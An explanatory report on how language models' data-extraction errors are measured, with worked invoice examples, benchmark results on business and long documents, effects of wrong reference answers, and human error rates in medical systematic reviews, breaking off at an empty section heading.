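# Error rates of language models in data extraction, and why a low average error rate is not enough for deployment

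## How language models extract and categorise data, and how their errors are counted

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Organisations increasingly use these models for the clerical work of turning documents into data that a database can store. Extraction means putting values stated in a document into named fields, such as date, amount or party. Categorisation means assigning each record one or more labels from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". The two tasks are technically similar. Google's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, presents both as uses of one feature, and a category field differs mainly in having a list of permitted answers. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) counts extraction among the most common uses of language models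 in working systems, with invoices and medical records as typical material.

### One invoice, step by step

In an invented example, a supplier in Spain bills a customer for 1.310,50 euros, using a point to separate thousands and a comma for decimals. The invoice is numbered 1042 and dated 5 March, with payment due on 4 April, and it includes the customer's purchase order number, 7740. The customer wants four values in its accounts: the invoice number, invoice date, total and purchase order number.

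The invoice arrives as a scan, so many firms first convert it to text with optical character recognition (OCR) software and pass the text to the model, though newer models can also read the image directly. In *OCR or Not?*, a study from the software company SAP and Stanford University, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on about 1,000 real business documents, using models from 2024 and 2025. Working from the image, a model misread the part number KL-840I as KL-8401. Another part number, MHX-1147Y, was returned with its first three letters in Greek characters, which look the same on screen but will not match the Latin letters in a parts database. OCR reduced such misreadings but led to layout errors. On one delivery note, the model took a quantity of 12 from a neighbouring row when the correct quantity was 3.

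The model receives the document along with a prompt, which is a set of written instructions. SAP's prompt told the model to act as a warehouse manager checking in a delivery and to skip any field it was unsure about. That instruction should produce more blanks and fewer guesses, which affects the error count. Without such an instruction, models tend to guess. *Correct and consistent extraction*, a University of Maryland course note, describes them as generally reluctant to say "I don't know" and reports little success in getting them to mark a doubtful field as unavailable.

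The model receives a schema along with the prompt. The schema lists the fields and their types, usually in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field name with a value. A vague field name makes mistakes more likely. If the customer's schema has a field named only "date", the model could fill it with either the invoice date or the due date. *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) lists these two dates, like billing and shipping address, as a pair that a system has to tell apart. Field types can also cause errors. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, requires every field to appear in the output, so a developer who wants to permit a blank has to add "null" as an allowed value. If the schema defines the order number as a number and the developer forgets to add "null", the model has to enter a number even when the invoice has no order number.

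For invoice 1042, the model returns the correct invoice number, total and purchase order, but gives the due date, 4 April, as the invoice date.

Software then checks the output before anything enters the database. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, describe a sequence of checks for invoices and receipts: whether the output parses as JSON and matches the schema, whether each value appears word for word in the OCR text, and whether the amounts add up to within 0.5%. All of these checks have gaps. If the OCR software misread a character, the word-for-word check rejects the correct value that the model read from the image. The software skips any sum with a missing amount, so a wrong amount in the same sum can go undetected. A program that reads the period as a decimal mark can also turn 1.310,50 into 1.31, and Hemmer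 and colleagues found that such mix-ups were the most common reason even their hand-corrected records failed the sums.

The wrong date on invoice 1042 passes all of these checks and enters the database. It has the right format, "4 April" appears on the page, and the date isn't used in any sum. If the accounting software allows thirty days from the invoice date, it schedules the payment for 4 May, a month late.

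### Counting the errors

To count errors, an evaluator compares the model's output with reference answers, the values the evaluator takes as correct. People usually write these answers and sometimes make mistakes. Singh and colleagues had both people and a language model check their reference answers for text documents, but samples still suggested an error rate of about 3% in those answers.

The error rate measured for a given model also depends on how strictly the evaluator defines a match. In one of SAP's documents, the page showed an item number as "002" but the reference answer was "2", so copying the page exactly counted as an error. Singh and colleagues' main measure requires an exact match, so "United States" gets no credit when the reference answer is "American". *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) lets the schema set a rule for each field: an exact match for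 identifiers, a small margin for amounts, and the same meaning for names.

Here is the output for invoice 1042 and four others, all invented. Where the output differs from the reference answer, the table gives both.

| Invoice | Invoice number | Invoice date | Total (€) | Purchase order number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1041 | 3 March | 1,200.00 | 7731 |
| B | 1042 | 4 April (reference: 5 March) | 1,310.50 | 7740 |
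| C | 1043 | blank (reference: 9 March) | 95.00 | blank (reference: 7752) |
| D | 1044 | 11 March | 2,480.00 | 7753 (reference: blank) |
| E | 1045 | 12 March | 640.00 | blank |

Invoice C shows two omissions, which are values that are in the document but missing from the output. Invoice D shows a fabrication, a value in the output that the document does not contain. The date extracted from invoice B is a wrong value but not a fabrication, because the document contains 4 April in another role. Some errors are harder to classify. KL-8401 appeared nowhere on SAP's document, so it meets the definition of a fabrication, but it is obviously a misreading of something that did appear. Ferguson and colleagues count a fabrication, which they call a hallucination, when the reference answer is blank and the output is not, and they treat a value extracted incorrectly as an accuracy error. Counts of fabrications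 from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

The table has 20 fields. The documents contain 18 values, because invoices D and E have no purchase order number. The model returned 17 values, of which 15 are correct. It also correctly left one field blank.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Field accuracy | Correct fields, out of all fields in all documents | 16/20 = 80% |
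| Average error rate | Wrong outputs, out of all outputs, every error counting as one | 4/20 = 20% |
| Document accuracy | Documents with every field correct, out of all documents | 2/5 = 40% |
| Precision | Correct values, out of the values the model returned | 15/17 = 88% |
| Recall | Correct values, out of the values the documents contain | 15/18 = 83% |
| Omission rate | Values left out, out of the values the documents contain | 2/18 = 11% |
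| Fabrication rate | Fabricated values, out of the values the model returned | 1/17 = 6% |

Many studies combine precision and recall into a single figure, F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In this example, F1 is 86%. An omission lowers only recall, and a fabrication lowers only precision. A wrong value, like the date on invoice B, lowers both.

Correct blanks count towards field accuracy but not towards precision or recall, so field accuracy can make a system look much better than it is. If the customer adds sixteen fields to the schema that none of these invoices contains, and the model leaves them all blank, field accuracy rises from 80% to 96% and the average error rate falls from 20% to 4%. The model has still made the same four errors, and the other five measures in the table do not change.

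Document accuracy, the share of documents with no errors, depends on how the errors cluster. If a model extracts four fields from each of five invoices and gets four of the 20 fields wrong, document accuracy is 80% when all the errors are in one invoice and 20% when they are spread over four. In general, if a share *e* of fields is wrong and each document has *k* fields, the share of documents with at least one error is between *e* and *k* × *e* (or 100%, if that is lower). If errors were independent across fields, document accuracy would be (1 − *e*)^*k*, which in this example is 0.8⁴, or 41%. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) reports a document-level score because field scores can stay high while every document contains a few small errors, and many business systems accept only fully correct records.

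To score a list, such as the lines of an invoice, the evaluator must also decide which returned line to compare with which reference line. Singh and colleagues match lines by position, so correct lines in the wrong order count as errors. Ferguson and colleagues use a language model to pair the lines, then count unpaired reference lines as missed and unpaired returned lines as spurious.

For categorisation, evaluators compute precision and recall for each label. Suppose two of the five invoices are duplicates of earlier ones, and the model correctly flags one as a duplicate but flags no others. Four of the five labels are right, so accuracy is 80%. Precision for "duplicate" is 100%, but recall is 50% because the model missed one of the two duplicates.

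### Why valid formatting does not make a value correct

Model developers can now nearly guarantee the format of a model's output, but not the accuracy of its content. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the method, called constrained decoding. A model generates its output one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, normally choosing from its whole vocabulary. With constrained decoding, software works out after each token which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the schema calls for a number, the model can only produce a number, but the procedure does not make it more likely to be the correct one.

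Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, promises valid JSON with the right field types and all required fields. The exceptions are mostly cases such as a refusal or an output cut off by the length limit. But OpenAI tells developers that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes", and that a model can fabricate values when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it will still try to fill in the fields. *VAREX* (2026), a test of extraction from documents, found that some small models returned the correct structure but left most of the fields empty. These models had fewer than four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

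*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes an invoice for $1,530.00 dated 12 February 2024, for which the output gives the date as 2024-02-31 and the total as 1530.50. A schema that asks for text in the date field accepts 31 February. The total is wrong by fifty cents, which would fall within the 0.5% tolerance that Hemmer and colleagues allow in their sums. Other errors are harder to spot because the values are plausible. One model that Singh and colleagues tested returned a product's target market as ages 25 to 35, when the meeting transcript gave it as 15 to 35. In the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since replaced, matched the schema on practically every text record but got every value right on about half of them.

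### The argument against relying on the average, and the reply

The claim under examination is that a low average error rate does not, by itself, show that a system is safe to put to use. It rests on five premises:

1. Errors differ in severity, meaning the harm or cost they cause if nobody corrects them.
2. An average error rate counts every error as one, so it cannot distinguish a system with cheap errors from a system with ruinous ones.
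3. At high volume, even a rare kind of error will probably occur.
4. A test of ordinary size will probably contain no example of it.
5. Automatic checks and human reviewers miss some of the errors that do occur.

If all five hold, a system can score very well in testing and still make a catastrophic error, one so harmful that it can outweigh the benefit of many correct outputs.

When customers are screened against lists of sanctioned people, a missed name, or a name wrongly marked as risky, is potentially catastrophic for the investigator relying on the list, according to OpenSanctions' *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction*. But it is hard to agree on how much worse one error is than another. When Tenckhoff and colleagues compare prompts, they deduct one point for a deviating value and two for a missing one. In explaining their main score, however, they write that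 a wrong value can silently corrupt later steps, whereas a missing field is often less severe.

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely errors can vary in size, though its evidence comes from data analysis rather than extraction. ChatGPT Codex 5.2 wrote 20 scripts for the same statistical task. Eight performed about as well as middling human experts, while two produced errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. A right-or-wrong score would count each of those two as one failure, the same as a near miss.

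Suppose one invoice in 10,000 triggers a disastrous error, independently of the rest. A firm that processes 100,000 invoices a year should expect ten such errors a year, but a test on 500 invoices has a 95% chance of containing none.

The fifth, the residual error rate, measures the errors an organisation is left with after automatic checks and human review. An error can pass automatic checks, as the date on invoice 1042 did. Human reviewers can miss errors too, because the output looks finished. Goh and Mueller, whose company sells a tool for finding doubtful fields, point out that a reader could easily take their faulty invoice record for an accurate one, and that finding the error takes much longer when a record has twenty fields or more.

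The opposing view is that a low average error rate is often good enough. Models should be compared with the clerks who would otherwise do the work, and clerks also make expensive mistakes that a small test would not reveal. *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, from Goh and Mueller's company Cleanlab, reports erroneous and inconsistent reference answers in every public benchmark it examined, and remarks that accurate extraction is evidently hard for human annotators too. Errors also matter little in many uses. A few misfiled receipts won't spoil a firm's rough estimate of its travel spending, and a wrong tag in a searchable archive delays someone by a minute. On this view, requiring proof about rare disasters before every deployment would keep useful systems out of work where no disaster is possible.

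Someone who takes this side can accept most of the five premises. The disagreement is about what to compare the model with and how many real uses contain an error serious enough to matter.

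## Error rates on business documents, by field and by whole document

Leading models now copy the text of a page almost perfectly. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) compared four systems that turn page images into text. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 0.13% of characters wrong, and the worst, a small open model called SmolDocling, got 4.4% wrong. The test used internal documents that outsiders cannot check, and the scoring ignored differences in capitalisation and formatting. If errors fell at random, even a 0.13% rate would put an error in about 1.3% of ten-character part numbers.

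Extraction is harder than just reading the text, because the model also has to decide which value belongs in which field. On 2026 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of documents with reference answers, the reported share of wrong values ranges from under 4% to over 95%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the documents and in how evaluators count errors.

### Wrong values in valid output

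Singh and colleagues tested extraction without the reading step by giving 21 models clean text from three sources: 5,000 records built from Wikipedia paragraphs, 209 from PDF pages that software had already transcribed, and 115 from meeting transcripts. In one record, two paragraphs mention the nationalities of two film directors, and the model has to return both and state whether they match. On the Wikipedia records, the best model, GLM-4.7, got 83% of values right. The best score was 67% on the PDF pages and 24% on the meeting transcripts, which are long and have several speakers.

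In Singh and colleagues' results, models whose output matched the schema more than 97% of the time got between 17% and 25% of the Wikipedia values wrong. They give the range for these models as 17% to 31%, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that matched the schema only 86% of the time and scored zero on every record where it didn't.

Even the narrower range probably overstates the errors that a business would care about. The schema for the film directors includes a free-text "reasoning" field, and exact matching counts a sound explanation as wrong if it is worded differently. On the Wikipedia records, GPT-5.4 scores 83% under exact matching and 89% under a measure that gives partial credit for shared words. Singh and colleagues also gave extra weight to records with complicated schemas and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever the provider allowed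 it. Their company, JigsawStack, entered its own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came fifth on the Wikipedia records.

At a Berlin university, Tenckhoff and colleagues used material closer to office work. Their 995 emails, such as sick-leave notices and requests to borrow equipment, each contain roughly five to nine values to extract. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the emails from prepared records, and people then checked them. The study is useful mainly because it separates three kinds of error: a missing key (the field is absent from the output), a missing value (the field is absent or blank), and a wrong value. One email can produce several kinds.

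When the same GPT-4o did the extraction, it made at least one error on 473 emails. Of those faulty outputs, 96% contained a wrong value, 9% a missing value and none a missing key. Missing keys were common only in the smallest models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped a key in 37% of its faulty outputs, and the 7-billion-parameter version in about 1%.

Forcing the output to fit the schema changed the mix of errors more than the number of correct emails. Tenckhoff and colleagues compared a prompt that merely contained the schema with one that also had software enforce it. Across all models, the two methods gave these totals:

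| Outcome | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Outputs that failed completely | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing keys or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong or surplus values | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement nearly eliminated the failures that a computer can detect, but it added thousands of errors that would pass automatic checks. Part of the increase comes from outputs that used to fail outright and now have their wrong values counted. Even so, a firm that loads the data straight into a database could easily be worse off with enforcement.

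### Outputs that fail completely

Ferguson and colleagues, at the AI software seller Contextual AI, report that six leading models got 4.6% of fields right, by far the lowest score of the year. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.5, all since replaced. Each received 35 PDFs, a mix of credit agreements, research papers, résumés, sports results, and the annual and quarterly reports that companies file with the US securities regulator. Of the 210 attempts, 107 (51%) produced valid output.

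Ferguson and colleagues counted every field in an invalid output as wrong. The same results give very different rates under other rules:

| What the evaluator counts | Share of fields correct |
|---|---|
| All fields, with invalid outputs counted as wrong | 844/18,516 = 4.6% |
| The same, leaving out company filings | 844/3,018 = 28.0% |
| Only the fields in valid outputs | 72.9% |

The company filings account for most of the difference. Their schema has 369 fields, compared with 12 to 31 for the other kinds of document, so seven filings supply 84% of all the fields in the test. No model returned valid output for any of the filings. The 72.9% figure implies that valid outputs held only about 1,160 of the 18,516 fields, and that about 310 of those were wrong. More than 17,000 of the fields counted as errors were in invalid outputs, which no program could use.

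Neither extreme is a good estimate of how often a wrong value would reach a database. The 72.9% overstates the models' performance, as Ferguson and colleagues warn, because the outputs that succeed come mostly from the easier documents. The 4.6% counts visible failures the same as silent ones. If an output doesn't parse, the firm's software detects it at once, and the firm can rerun the document or hand it to a clerk. That takes time but puts no false figure in the accounts.

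Many of the failures were mundane. In 31 of the 103 invalid outputs, the model had left a comma before a closing bracket, which a short script could remove. Another 20 came from Anthropic's limit of 100 pages per PDF, which prevented the Claude models from processing any of the ten credit agreements. In 41 cases, the model returned nothing.

When Ferguson and colleagues turned on constrained decoding, which should prevent comma errors, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. The providers' software rejected some schemas as too complex, including the résumé schema, which had worked 62% of the time when included in the prompt. A provider's guarantee of valid format therefore applies only to schemas that the provider accepts.

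Results were much better when the schema was short and the model could read the file. GPT-5 got 87% of fields right on credit agreements, which average 137 pages but have only 13 fields to extract.

### From field accuracy to document accuracy

In Tenckhoff and colleagues' email test, GPT-4o scored a field-level F1 of 96% (with partial credit for near misses), but only 52% of its outputs were fully correct. A simple probability model explains this gap.

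If errors are independent, the chances that each field is correct multiply. With a probability *p* of error in each field, all *n* fields of a document are correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula applied earlier to the five invoices. For schemas of different sizes, that gives the following document accuracy:

| Field accuracy | 7 fields | 20 fields | 56 fields | 369 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
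| 95% | 70% | 36% | 6% | 0% |
| 98% | 87% | 67% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 93% | 82% | 57% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 69% |

Under these assumptions, a firm that wants 99% of its 56-field records to be error-free needs a model that gets no more than about one field in 5,600 wrong.

Goh and Mueller wrote mainly about a method for detecting errors, but they also published both field and document accuracy, so the formula can be checked against their results. They ran five models from 2025 on four sets of documents. Each cell below gives field accuracy, then document accuracy, in percent.

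| Documents | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news and filings | 92.2 / 58.0 | 94.9 / 70.0 | 91.9 / 55.7 | 88.7 / 42.2 | 93.5 / 62.4 |
| Messages with personal data | 96.6 / 26.0 | 97.9 / 46.0 | 97.3 / 33.0 | 97.2 / 30.0 | 97.9 / 44.0 |
| Insurance claims | 75.0 / 33.3 | 76.7 / 30.0 | 75.8 / 30.0 | 77.5 / 40.0 | 77.5 / 30.0 |
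| Data tables | 86.3 / 45.0 | 95.6 / 76.0 | 82.9 / 28.0 | 94.4 / 72.0 | 96.4 / 77.0 |

GPT-5 had higher field accuracy on the personal data than on the financial texts (97.9% against 94.9%), but much lower document accuracy (46% against 70%). A buyer who looked only at field accuracy would wrongly conclude that the personal data task was safer to automate.

The prediction depends on the number of fields. The financial schema has seven: company, date, location, money, person, product and quantity. The personal-data schema has 56, from account name to zip code, and the example output that Goh and Mueller print does list 56. (For the data tables, their text gives seven fields but their example shows eight, so that set is less suited to an exact test.) The formula then predicts these document accuracies:

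| Model | Financial: predicted | Financial: observed | Personal data: predicted | Personal data: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57% | 58% | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 70% | 30% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 56% | 22% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 42% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 62% | 30% | 44% |

The formula is almost exactly right for all five models on the financial texts. On the personal data, it overestimates the share of messages with at least one error by 10 to 16 percentage points for every model, so the errors must cluster in some of the messages. GPT-5 averaged about 1.2 errors per message (56 × 2.1%), and since 54% of messages had at least one, the faulty messages had about 2.2 each.

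One likely cause is that a value in the wrong field often counts as two errors, one in the field where it belongs and one in the field where it appears. Given a sentence about a shareholder named Crestview that might sell "its stake in us", GPT-4.1-mini returned "us" as a location and left the company field blank. Some texts are also confusing. Given a message about a sex education seminar, the same model returned "sex" as a person's sex and got the compass direction wrong.

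Differences in difficulty between fields can't explain the gap, because when errors are independent, unequal difficulty lowers document accuracy. If a model extracts two independent fields with 90% accuracy each, it gets both right 81% of the time. If its accuracy is 100% on one and 80% on the other, the average is the same, but it gets both right only 80% of the time. Under independence, (1 − *p*)^*n* is therefore the highest document accuracy that a given average can produce, and anything reliably above it shows that errors cluster. The close match on the financial texts doesn't prove independence, because a few hard fields may be lowering document accuracy by about as much as clustering raises it.

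For the insurance claims, by contrast, GPT-5's observed result was lower than predicted, at 30% compared with the 35% predicted from four fields. Each field contains several smaller values, and one field may be much harder to extract than the others. The published scores are also consistent with a test set of only 30 claims, so the five-point gap could be due to chance.

Most of the 56 personal-data fields are blank in any given message. In the printed example, 52 are blank, so a program that returned nothing would score 93% field accuracy on it. The 97.9% field accuracy is less impressive compared with that baseline.

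### Very long documents

An unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, comes from LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction service called LlamaExtract. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) used it to test 14 systems on 370 business documents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 of 88% on documents of up to ten pages, 28% on documents of more than 50 pages, and 1.5% on tables with more than a thousand rows. Nearly all the extra errors were omissions, because the model stopped before it reached the later rows.

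Giving models tools helped a good deal. Coding agents can write and run programs, go back to the document and revise their answers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, scored 90% on short documents and 88% on long ones. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, fell from 96% on short documents to 79% on long ones.

The documents in micro1's *LongExtractionBench* are longer still, averaging 358 pages and about 88,700 values, most of them in tables of official statistics and financial data. Reducto, an extraction vendor, commissioned the test, and its product came first. The table below gives recall, counted in table rows rather than single values. micro1 averaged recall over the documents each system finished. The last column shows recall recalculated over all 225 documents, with zero for each one the system didn't finish.

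| System | Documents finished | Recall, finished documents | Recall, all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducto Deep Extract | 225 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Extend | 210 | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| LlamaExtract (Agentic) | 203 | 77.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 198 | 52.7% | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 116 | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Datalab Extract | 166 | 33.8% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 112 | 48.6% | 24.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 96.2% for the accuracy of individual values, but that score covers only the rows it returned. On the average document it finished, it left out or mismatched nearly half of the table's rows. Someone who spot-checked its output against the source would find almost every value correct and could easily overlook the missing rows.

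The models that did not finish mostly ran into size limits. Claude and Gemini each broke off more than 60 documents partway through because they had reached the maximum length of an output, while GPT-5.5 failed on 27 documents that were too long for it to take in. (micro1's summary of failure rates has the Claude and Gemini rows the wrong way round. Its other counts agree on 109 failures for Claude and 81 for Gemini, which also turned down 32 documents at the start.)

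The rankings of the commercial products deserve little trust. LlamaExtract beat Reducto in LlamaIndex's test, with an F1 of 95.6% against 90.4%, but lost to it in the test that micro1 ran and Reducto paid for. micro1 used LlamaExtract's Agentic tier, whereas LlamaIndex got its best result from the higher Agentic Plus tier. Both vendors also gain if customers believe that a plain model can't do the job alone. Still, both tests found that plain models fail in the same way on long tables, and the size limits that micro1 recorded give a mechanical reason for these failures.

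### Models released since mid-2026

The most recent large test is from November 2026 and again comes from LlamaIndex. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench Pro*, ran 18 systems on 100 synthetic documents with 144,141 values in all. Many of those values are not simply there to copy. The system has to apply a rule stated elsewhere in the document, add up selected rows, or read a chart or a diagram. Some of the results:

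| System | Average F1 | Documents with every value correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, maximum effort | 92.7% | 56% |
| Gemini CLI with Argon | 61.8% | 40% |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.8% | 13% |

The best systems of late 2026 still got about four in ten of these documents at least partly wrong. The average is also a poor guide to which system produces the most usable documents. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Argon, a Google model, by 14 points on F1, yet Argon got three times as many documents completely right. Runs that failed or took more than three hours scored zero, which probably explains much of Argon's low average.

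Errors clustered far more in the business documents than in the personal-data messages. The 25 documents built around charts and maps have 54 values each on average, and GPT-6 Astra's F1 on them was 94.7%. It got 64% of these documents fully right, compared with the roughly 5% expected if its errors had been independent.

A single misunderstanding can make many values wrong. One document contains a list of an investment firm's holdings, followed by several amendments. According to a note near the front, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces everything before it. A system that misses the note and uses the original list gets 308 of 3,986 values wrong. In a report on television advertising, a system that fails to apply a cap to one row gets 21 of the 35 requested values wrong, because that row is used in many of the totals. A firm that treated the 308 errors in the first case as separate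 problems would misjudge what needs fixing, since they all have the same cause.

These scores do not predict how the same systems would do on ordinary invoices, because Zhang and colleagues built the test to be hard. They tried each draft document on a group of systems, aiming for documents that few or none could extract perfectly. The final test included some of those same systems. They point out that many extraction systems now score above 95% on the main measures of most earlier benchmarks. They ran each system once per document and did not measure how well people would do. They did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

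Reaching this accuracy is also slow and fairly expensive. GPT-6 Astra cost 95 cents a page and Opus 5.5 cost 41 cents. When the time limit per document was cut from three hours to 30 minutes, Opus's share of perfect documents dropped from 61% to 51%.

### When the reference answers are wrong

All these rates depend on the reference answers being correct, and often some of them aren't. Goh and Mueller compared the answers in public datasets with the texts. In one message, the reference gives an examination date, 18/01/1960, as a date of birth. In a collection of leases, the reference for one end date is the phrase "five years", and for another it is a clause about the French commercial code. For a third lease, with a five-year term starting on 1 January 2009, the reference gives an end date of 31 December 2014, which is a year too late.

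Other cases are disagreements about definitions. One dataset labels "assets" as a financial entity in one sentence and leaves it unlabelled in a similar one, and it files Louisiana under political entities but Texas under locations. A model can match both labels in each pair only by luck. Goh and Mueller handled such cases in their own version by removing five ambiguous fields and merging two others. Their scores are more trustworthy as a result, but the task is a little easier than the one a business might face, because real schemas have vague fields too.

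Cleanlab does not report what share of the reference answers was wrong. It also has an interest in the finding, since it used its own software to search for the mistakes. But it prints the examples with the source text, and any reader can verify that most of them are errors.

Such mistakes matter most when the model is good. Let *e* be the model's true error rate and *r* the share of reference values that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, and the model never happens to make the same mistake as the reference, a field counts as correct only when both are right. The measured error rate is then 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*). With *r* at 3%, about the rate that Singh and colleagues estimated for their text records, the results are:

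| True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 22.4% |

If 3% of the reference values are wrong at random, a model with a true error rate of 1% appears to have an error rate of 4%, and about three-quarters of its apparent errors are mistakes in the reference. A model that makes half as many errors looks only slightly better, at 3.5%. At a true error rate of 20%, the same mistakes in the reference make little proportional difference to the measured rate. They affect document accuracy more. With 20 fields per document, even a perfect model would appear to get only 54% of documents right.

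When mismatches between the model's output and the reference are rare, it is practical to have a person review each one and decide which is correct. This fixes the cases in which the model was right and the reference wrong, but it misses those in which both are wrong in the same way, because they produce no mismatch.

When models help write the reference answers, the reference may contain the same mistakes as the models being tested. For micro1's test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the reference answers. People settled the disagreements but checked only a sample of the values on which the two models agreed. GPT-5.5 was then tested against these answers. LlamaIndex's July benchmark accepted a value from a real document into the reference without further dispute if all of several extraction systems had returned it. If half of a model's errors are also in the reference, a true error rate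 of 1% will be measured as 0.5%, so a very low measured rate could mean either that the model is very good or that the reference contains the same errors.

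## Error rates on medical and research papers, compared with human extractors

Whether a model's error rate is acceptable depends partly on how often people make mistakes in the same work. The evidence on this is unusually good in medicine, because medical researchers have measured human extraction errors for about twenty years.

A systematic review gathers all the studies that meet set criteria on one question, such as whether an antibiotic causes diarrhoea. A meta-analysis then combines their results into one estimate. Before the results can be combined, someone has to read each study and copy its details into a table, such as how many patients were in each group, how many had the outcome, and what dose they took. Gartlehner (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes two ways to do this. Either two people fill in the table independently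 and then settle their differences, or one person fills it in and another checks it.

Reviewers take this trouble because the counts are often small, so a single error can change the result. *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial of 100 patients, split evenly between treated and untreated groups, in which two treated patients and one untreated patient die. The relative risk of death is 2. A reviewer who records one death in the treated group instead of two gets a relative risk of 1, which means no difference between the groups.

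Guidelines for data extraction are stricter where errors matter more. According to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), the review organisation Cochrane considers double extraction particularly important for outcome data but doesn't require it for study characteristics. The US Institute of Medicine calls for at least two people to extract numbers and other critical data.

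### How often people make mistakes

In a 2006 trial by Buscemi and colleagues, the error rate was 17.7% when one person extracted and another checked, and 14.5% when two people worked independently. A second trial, in 2018, found rates of 16% and 15%. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) cite both in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* and add a third, in which they asked 99 postgraduate students in China to extract four numbers from each of 20 trial reports. Working alone, the students got 35.2% of the numbers wrong. When 43 pairs compared answers and agreed on a final version, 22.4% were still wrong.

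These students were paid about $22 each and were reading in a foreign language, so professional reviewers probably do better. Comparing answers removed many wrong numbers but did not reduce how often correct numbers were entered under the wrong treatment group, which may also be true outside this trial. These misplaced numbers affected 10% of trial reports before the comparison and 13% after it.

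Checking can fail even in research on extraction errors. Mathes and colleagues had one person extract the data for their review and another verify it, but their text still gives the gap in the 2006 trial as a risk difference of 21.7%. The two rates are 3.2 percentage points apart, and 21.7% is the relative difference, as their table labels it.

Published reviews contain many data extraction errors. Xu and colleagues compared 10,386 trial entries in 201 reviews of side effects with the original sources and could not reproduce 17.0% of the entries. Since 83% of the reviews reported using two extractors, which is the recommended method, this is close to the error rate that remains when that method is used. One meta-analysis listed 482 patients with heart failure in a trial that had reported 68; 482 was the number who had stopped treatment because of toxicity.

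Some of the 17.0% may not be errors. In 30% of these cases, the outcome was defined so unclearly that nobody could tell where the reviewers' number had come from. Without those cases, the rate is 11.9%.

The 829 meta-analyses averaged about 12.5 trials each, and 67% of them had at least one wrong entry. If errors were independent, roughly 90% would have had one. Human errors therefore seem to cluster, as the models' errors did on business documents, although differences in the size of the meta-analyses explain part of the gap between 67% and 90%.

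People can also be much more accurate than this. Xu and colleagues' own four extractors, who were experienced and were copying counts from published reviews, had error rates between 0.5% and 5.4% when colleagues double-checked their work. Human error rates, like those of models, vary too much for a single figure to be meaningful.

### How often human errors change a pooled result

How often human extraction errors matter depends heavily on how large a change in the results counts. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007) checked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 17 of the 27, at least one trial's result was off by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. They then checked ten meta-analyses with such errors in full, and seven had pooled results that were off by more than that amount. Jones and colleagues (2005) found errors in 20 of 34 Cochrane reviews. All of the errors changed the summary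 figures, but the researchers judged that none changed a review's conclusions.

Xu and colleagues recalculated 288 meta-analyses that contained errors, leaving out any with unclear definitions:

| Effect of correcting the data | Share of the 288 meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Pooled estimate changed by at least 20% | 12.8% |
| Pooled estimate changed by at least 50% | 4.5% |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 6.6% |
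| Direction of the effect reversed | 3.5% |

Most human extraction errors therefore do not change the conclusion, but a few reverse it. In eight of the ten reversals, the treatment appeared to increase the risk of a side effect before the data were corrected and to reduce it afterward.

### Studies in which models got about 90% right or more

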